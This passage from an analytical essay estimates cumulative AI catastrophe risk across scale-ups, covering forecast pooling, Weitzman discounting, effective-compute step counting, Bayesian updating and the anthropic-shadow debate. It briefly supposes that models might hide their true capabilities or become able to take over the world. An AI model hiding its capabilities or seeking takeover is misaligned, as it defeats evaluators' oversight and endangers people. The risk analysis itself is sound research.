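The same problem arises when the range comes from several people. Suppose one of the official's two forecasters puts the hazard at 1% per scale-up and the other puts it at 50%, and each is sure that it stays the same. To get the risk over six scale-ups, the official could pool the two hazards and compound the result, or compound each forecaster's hazard first, which gives 5.9% and 98.4%, and then pool those.

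| Pooling method | Pool, then compound | Compound, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 83% | 52% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 44% | 66% |
| Geometric mean of the chances of avoiding catastrophe | 88% | 88% |

Compounding each forecaster's risk before combining the two lowers the result by 31 percentage points with the average, but raises it by 23 points with the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of influence to whichever forecaster is more extreme, which is the sceptic for a single step and the worried forecaster for six. Over six steps, the worried forecaster's odds rise from 1:1 to 63:1, while the sceptic's rise only about sixfold.

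The last row doesn't depend on whether the forecasts are combined or compounded first, because taking a geometric mean and multiplying over steps give the same result in either order. That consistency is no reason to use this method, which gives an even higher risk than compounding the average hazard, although neither forecaster's view implies that the sceptic should be given so little weight. With an odd number of forecasters, the median doesn't depend on the order either, because compounding never changes which forecaster is in the middle.

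As with the stages of Carlsmith's argument, whether to average or compound first depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one forecaster is right about every step, the official should compound each forecaster's hazards and then average the results. If which forecaster is right can vary independently from step to step, the official should average the hazards first. That independence is plausible if they disagree about which company will train the next model, but not if they disagree about whether people can control advanced AI.

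If the two forecasters are instead making noisy guesses at the same hazard, the truth probably lies between them. The official could then start from the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of 9.1%, but should still allow for the remaining uncertainty. The hazard is still fixed and unknown, so the official should average the chances of getting through the scale-ups over whatever distribution they choose for it.

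The order also changes how much weight the worried forecaster must get before the six-step risk passes one half. That forecaster must have at least a 48% chance of being right if the official compounds first, but a 20% chance appears to be enough if the official averages the hazards first. An official who wrongly averaged first could conclude that catastrophe was more likely than not while thinking that the sceptic was probably right.

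When the risk per step is small, it makes little difference whether the official averages the forecasts before or after compounding them. If one forecaster estimates a 0.1% risk per step and another estimates 3%, the combined risk over six steps is 8.9% if the official averages first and 8.7% if the official compounds first.

Compounding first makes the steps dependent in the pooled opinion, although each forecaster considers them independent. This dependence is reasonable if one of the forecasters is right, as in the earlier example of two accidents. Dietrich and List suggest that a pooled opinion only needs to preserve independence that reflects how events cause one another. Here, the steps share a possible cause, the difficulty of controlling AI.

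### Weitzman's argument about interest rates

Economists arrived at the same mathematics by comparing costs today with benefits in the distant future, such as less climate damage. They discount the future benefit at an interest rate *r*, so a dollar in *t* years is worth e^(−*rt*) today. The probability of surviving *t* years at a constant hazard rate *r* is also e^(−*rt*).

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that when future interest rates are uncertain, one should average the discount factors, e^(−*rt*), rather than the rates. Suppose the rate will be either 1% or 7% forever, with equal probability. At the average rate of 4%, $100 in a century is worth $1.83 today. But the $100 is worth $36.79 today at 1% and $0.09 at 7%, and the average of those two values is $18.44, about ten times as much.

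The effective rate, meaning the single rate that would give the same value, is 1.7% over one century and 1.35% over two, and it keeps falling towards 1%. In Weitzman's proof, the rate at which value declines at any moment is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability times its discount factor. Higher rates have discount factors that shrink faster, so eventually almost all the weight is on the lowest rate. At each moment, the average falls at a speed equal to the variance of the possible rates under the same weights.

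When the hazard is fixed but unknown, the lowest hazard dominates the chance of getting through many scale-ups in the same way. In the easy-or-hard example, the chance of getting through ten scale-ups is 45.3%, and 99.9% of that comes from the easy case. With the even spread, the shift toward low hazards is slower, but hazards below 7.1%, which start with half the weight, account for 82% of the chance of getting through ten scale-ups.

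However, an official who used only the lowest hazard would underestimate the total risk. The lowest hazard determines the risk late in the series, but the high ones cause most of the risk early on. In the easy-or-hard example, a hazard of 1% gives a ten-step risk of 10%, but the correct figure is 55%.

Weitzman's argument was controversial because a similar argument gives the opposite result. Christian Gollier pointed out that one could instead average how much a dollar invested today would grow to. At 1% it becomes $2.72 in a century, and at 7% it becomes $1,097. The average is about $550, which implies a rate of 6.3%, and over longer periods the implied rate rises towards the highest possible one. *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman, 2009) reconciled the two approaches by accounting for the fact that a dollar is worth more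 to people in a poor future than in a rich one. Both then give a rate that declines over time towards the lowest possible one.

The law of total probability is enough to justify averaging the chances of getting through a series of steps, so the puzzle about averaging discount factors doesn't arise for catastrophes. Averaging discount factors needs an economic justification because it compares dollars across futures in which people are richer or poorer.

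### How long does the hazard last?

Weitzman's result depends on persistence, as the results for scale-ups do. If interest rates vary but always return to a known average, the lowest rate may dominate for centuries but not forever. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) tested the effect on two centuries of American interest rates, using one model in which changes last and another in which rates drift back to an average, but the data were not enough to determine which model was right.

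Gollier and Weitzman note that some of the uncertainty is permanent, because even if rates return to an average, nobody knows exactly what that average is. Similarly, the hazard from AI may vary from one scale-up to the next, but if its long-run average is unknown, the official should still compound each possible average separately.

Data on how often something fails can't always show whether the hazard is constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a current example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR plots how often an AI agent completes a task against how long the task takes a person. Success falls as tasks get longer, but more slowly for long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. Some analysts therefore concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

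Zhao proves that such curves would also appear if every task had a constant hazard and some tasks were harder than others. Suppose half of a large set of tasks have a 1% chance of failing at each step and the other half have a 50% chance. Among the tasks still running, 25.5% fail at the first step but only 2.6% at the sixth. The rate falls because most of the hard tasks have already failed, not because any task has become easier.

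Running the same task several times helps separate the explanations. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, an agent should tend to succeed every time or fail every time on a given task. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Nobody can rerun the history of AI to see how often it ends in catastrophe. To decide how much of the hazard is fixed, the official therefore has to consider what causes it, and Tallinn's range alone isn't enough to determine that.

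## Counting the scale-ups and revising the risk after each one

The cumulative risk depends on both the number of steps and the hazard at each one, and people count steps in different ways. Tallinn gave the range "per generation, per 10x-ing of compute", which equates a new generation of models with a tenfold increase in compute. Since then, developers have made much of their progress by improving their methods.

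### What counts as one step

The simplest definition of a scale-up is ten times more raw compute, measured in arithmetic operations. Outside analysts usually put GPT-4's training run at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶. Almost four years after GPT-4, these models used less than five times its estimated compute, which is less than one scale-up (log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7).

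The figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows pretraining on text, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there adds that the word "most" allows for larger models. If Anthropic's biggest 2026 model used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, as the commenter supposes, it is 1.2 steps beyond GPT-4.

Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. *Effective compute* takes this into account by asking how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the difference by combining many tests into one ability score *C* and relating it to training compute *F*:

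*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* rises as methods improve. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. At the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Over the 3.75 years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to December 2026, methods improving at that rate have the same effect as 2.9 tenfold increases in compute. Adding the 0.7 from raw compute gives 3.6.

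A step could also be a fixed gain in ability, such as the gain from ten times more compute. In Ho and colleagues' model, that much extra compute raises the score by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39. The frontier score rose by 0.55 a year, or 1.4 such steps. If that trend continued through 2026, the total since GPT-4 is 5.3 steps.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families run from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and other studies disagree too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the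 compute needed to match a capability level already reached falls about twentyfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

| One step is ten times more… | Steps since GPT-4 | Total risk at 7% per step |
|---|---|---|
| compute | 0.7 | 5% |
| effective compute, efficiency up 1.9× a year | 1.7 | 12% |
| effective compute, efficiency up 6× a year | 3.6 | 23% |
| effective compute, efficiency up 20× a year | 5.6 | 33% |
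| compute, or the same gain in ability from any source | 5.3 | 32% |

The first four rows assume a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The last follows the frontier as a whole, where compute grew faster.

Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a method multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by 4 at 10²⁵. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per run, so they may have missed most of the benefit of such methods. Because the benefit depends on scale, no single multiplier converts compute into effective compute for runs of every size.

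### The hazard has to match the step

The hazard per step has to change when the definition of a step changes. Methods also improved during each of Tallinn's tenfold increases in compute. If each generation took a year and efficiency rose sixfold in that time, effective compute grew 60-fold per generation, or 1.8 tenfold steps. A 7% hazard per generation is then 4% per tenfold step in effective compute. The 3.6 steps since GPT-4 amount to two generations, with a total risk of 14% instead of the table's 23%.

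The definition also affects how long the series can last. Tallinn expected it to end when compute ran out, but methods can keep improving after that. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs barely grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic once described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. An official who required a safety review only after each tenfold increase in compute could miss several large gains in ability.

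Ability is also hard to measure directly. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no scale of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, can miss progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

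Another measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. By Ho and colleagues' rough conversion, a gain in ability equivalent to ten times more compute makes the time horizon about four times as long. Each step is therefore about two doublings and would take a little over seven months, so six steps would take about 3.7 years.

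This count also depends on the tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's data with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected.

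The pace may be changing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising. Six steps take 4.2 years at Ho and colleagues' average pace but 2.1 years at double that pace, which halves the time available to make each step safer.

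### Several developers taking the same step

Several companies usually reach a new level of ability within months of each other. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units, or half a step. Whether the later arrivals add much risk depends on what makes the step dangerous.

Suppose each developer's risk is 7%. If it comes entirely from a shared cause, such as an alignment method that everyone uses and that fails at this level, either all the developers fail or none do, so the total risk is 7% however many there are. If the causes are entirely separate, such as each company's own security failures, the total risk for *m* developers is 1 − 0.93ᵐ. A mixed case could have a 3.5% chance of a shared failure and, if that doesn't happen, a 3.6% chance of a separate failure at each developer.

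| Cause of the risk | One step, 3 developers | One step, 12 developers | Six steps, 3 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 7% | 7% | 35% |
| About half shared | 14% | 38% | 58% |
| Separate | 20% | 58% | 73% |

The columns use Tallinn's counts. On The Cognitive Revolution, he treated three groups as the leaders in 2023 and guessed that about a dozen could run a GPT-5-scale project two years later. He had found a much stronger safety culture at Anthropic than elsewhere, but called such differences "second order" compared with the size of the risk everyone was taking. That suggests he saw the risk as mostly shared. His range may also have covered everyone who takes a given step, in which case multiplying it by the number of developers would count the same risk several times.

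The number of developers keeps growing as costs fall. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, matching a given model takes a tenth of the compute after about 15 months. backslashN worries that this undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones could soon be enough to train dangerous models. A level of ability that a few careful companies reached safely could then still cause a catastrophe when someone else reaches it.

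Counting only the frontier leaves out these repeated steps. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The frontier did not speed up fourfold, because first one company led it and then the other. If the risk is shared, the official should count the frontier's steps, but if the risks are separate, the official should add up every company's steps, including those that only catch up with the leader.

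### When the hazard rises or falls

The hazard may change as models become more capable. The combined risk is then 1 minus the product of the separate chances of getting through each step.

Even a low starting hazard can add up quickly if it rises. In 2025, the author of an online essay argued that the next generation of language models had at least a 0.4% chance of putting humanity on a path to extinction. The author thought nobody could be more than 99.9% sure of any of four things:

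- Trends in capability will continue without a sudden jump.
- Current models aren't hiding how capable they are.
- The next generation won't be capable enough to take over the world.
- The list contains no other serious mistake.

Four chances of 0.1% add up to about 0.4%. The risk of extinction could be lower, because being wrong on one of these points would not always lead to extinction. For example, a jump in capability could still produce a harmless model. The errors could also overlap, which would make the chance of at least one of them lower than 0.4%. But 99.9% is a lot of confidence to have about any of these points, and at 99% each the total would be about 4%.

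A constant hazard of 0.4% per generation adds up to a 2.4% risk over six generations. If the hazard starts at 0.4% and doubles each generation, it reaches 12.8% in the sixth, and the cumulative risk is 23%. Stopping after five generations would nearly halve that risk, to 12%.

A hazard that starts at 7% and doubles at each step would pass 100% at the fifth step, so the doubling can't continue indefinitely. Doubling the odds instead avoids this and gives a 95% risk over six steps. If the hazard stays at 7%, the six-step risk is 35%. If it halves at each step, the six-step risk is 13%, and the total risk never exceeds 14% however many steps follow.

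One reason to expect the hazard to rise is that models may become harder to control. Tallinn described modern training as "summon and tame", in which developers create a mind they don't understand and then try to make it behave. He thought this worked only while the mind was not very powerful. Automated research could also leave people less time to understand each model before the next one arrives. According to the essay, the risk from the next model had risen over the previous year, mainly because AI systems had become better at reasoning about hard problems.

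There are also reasons to expect the hazard to fall. The same author noted that each new model adds a point to the capability curve, which makes the next model's abilities easier to predict, but thought this mattered less than the growth in ability. Tallinn saw some value in people misusing weak models, because society could learn how harmful misuse of stronger ones would be. He also thought a pause would give companies an incentive to find more responsible ways to run their experiments. Training another model doesn't guarantee any of these benefits, so anyone who forecasts a falling hazard should name the work that will reduce it.

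### What developers say about individual models

Developers' safety reports ought to help track how the risk changes, but many of their conclusions are about thresholds, which are hard to convert into probabilities. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's reports, supports the company's decision to release the model under its ASL-3 safety standard. But it argues that the assessment process is breaking down and is not on track to judge the later Opus 5 reliably.

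Another threshold concerns AI's contribution to AI research. Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In a securities filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. The threshold measures the speed of progress and doesn't give a probability of catastrophe.

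A favourable safety assessment can lower a risk estimate, but the size of the reduction depends on how often the assessment would miss a dangerous model. Suppose a model has a 7% chance of being dangerous, and the assessment always clears safe models. If it also clears 20% of dangerous ones, a model that passes has a 1.5% chance of being dangerous. If it clears 80% of them, the chance is still 5.7%.

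Outsiders often can't estimate that error rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to rely on its judgement of evidence they can't see.

### Updating after a safe step

If the hazard is fixed but unknown, each safe step is evidence that it is low. Suppose half the weight is on 1% and half on 50%. A safe step has a probability of 99% under the first hazard and 50% under the second, so by Bayes' rule the weight on 50% falls to

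0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 33.6%.

The hazard for the next step is 0.336 × 50% + 0.664 × 1%, or 17.4%, down from 25.5%. An even spread over the same range on a logarithmic scale falls more slowly:

| Safe steps so far | Next hazard, half the weight on each end | Next hazard, even logarithmic spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 17.4% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 8.1% |
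| 6 | 1.8% | 6.0% |

The cumulative risks for a fixed unknown hazard already include this update, so someone who calculates a six-step risk in advance shouldn't lower it again because the early steps may turn out safe. The update matters after some steps have happened, when the official needs to know the risk of the remaining ones.

This calculation also depends on what counts as a step. If risks of 1% and 50% per step had equal weight when GPT-4 came out, and the world has safely taken 0.7 steps since then, the risk from the next step is about 20%. If it has taken 5.3 steps, the risk is only 2.3%. An official could get a reassuring figure by counting small improvements as full steps, each with a separate 1% to 50% risk.

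One safe scale-up can't show that an earlier risk estimate was wrong. Tallinn stood by his range for GPT-4 because he judged the risk by what he had known beforehand, without having looked closely at the model's training. A safe outcome has a probability of 93% if the risk was 7% and 99% if it was 1%, so it favours the lower figure by only 1.06 to 1.

### Why safe weak models may say little about strong ones

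The table assumes that a dangerous kind of AI would have been just as dangerous at the earlier steps. But a model that can't carry out complicated plans is unlikely to kill everyone, whatever its goals. Suppose that, if AI is hard to control, the hazard is 50% for strong models but only 2% for weak ones. After one safe weak model, the probability that AI is hard to control falls only from 50% to 49.7%, so the hazard for the first strong model is still about 25%.

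The risk per step can even rise after a run of safe steps. Tallinn compared AI development to moving through fog towards a cliff that was starting to become visible but might still be a mirage. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the cliff exists, and if it does, it is equally likely to be at any of the next ten steps. The first step has a 5% risk. After six safe steps, the probability that the cliff exists has fallen to 29%, but if it does exist, it must be at one of the four remaining steps. The next step therefore has a 7.1% risk.

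The official should therefore ask whether the model at each safe step had the ability and opportunity to cause a catastrophe. If it had both, the lack of a catastrophe is good evidence that similar models are safe, but if it had neither, this is mainly evidence about the model's own level of ability.

### Can survivors count their survival as evidence?

A more basic objection to updating on safe steps is that surviving observers always see a record without extinction, however dangerous the steps were, because a step that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. In *Anthropic shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. "Anthropic" here means "relating to human observers", not the company.

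Ćirković's earlier *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a simple model. A catastrophe in Earth's past has a prior probability *P*, and humans still come to exist after it with probability *Q*. Among histories that contain humans, the share with the catastrophe is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, the share is 9.1%. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own past would get a figure more than five times too low. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, no observer would have one in their past.

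Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the fact that only survivors can observe the historical record does not create an observation selection bias in estimates based on it. One reply to the anthropic shadow argument is that it leaves out the evidence of survival itself. A dangerous world is less likely to contain survivors, so being alive to see a safe record is evidence that the danger is low.

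If there were 1,000 worlds with a 1% hazard and 1,000 with a 50% hazard, about 990 of the first kind and 500 of the second would still have people in them after one step. Survivors in both kinds would see the same record, and about 500 of the 1,490 surviving worlds would have the 50% hazard. A survivor with no other information should therefore put the chance of being in one of those worlds at 33.6%, the same figure Bayes' rule gave above.

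A reader of Thomas's paper raised a counterexample. Most planets can't support life, but it's no surprise that humans live on one that does, because they couldn't have found themselves anywhere else. Because of this selection effect, Earth's habitability is weak evidence of how common habitable planets are, since in a large enough universe observers will exist somewhere even if such planets are rare.

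AI scale-ups differ from asteroid impacts in the distant past because the people who survived a scale-up already existed before it. In early 2023, someone could have given GPT-4 a 99% chance of being safe on one theory and a 50% chance on another. Learning that it was safe should then favour the first theory in the ordinary way. Similarly, someone who survives six rounds of Russian roulette, spinning the cylinder each time, has good reason to suspect that the gun is empty, even though they couldn't have observed any other result. Nobody was there to make such a prediction about the asteroids, so the argument for counting survival is less direct in that case.

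The dispute has continued. *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) defends the idea of the shadow, arguing that it makes humanity more likely to be living in a world where a natural catastrophe is long overdue and a small human action could trigger it. Theories of anthropic reasoning also disagree about the related doomsday argument, which concerns whether people's place in history is evidence about how much longer humanity will last.

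With half the weight on each end of Tallinn's range, the risk from the next scale-up after six safe ones is 1.8% if survival counts as evidence and still 25.5% if it doesn't. An official who is 90% confident that survival counts should use 0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 25.5%, or 4.2%, which is more than double the estimate without that doubt.
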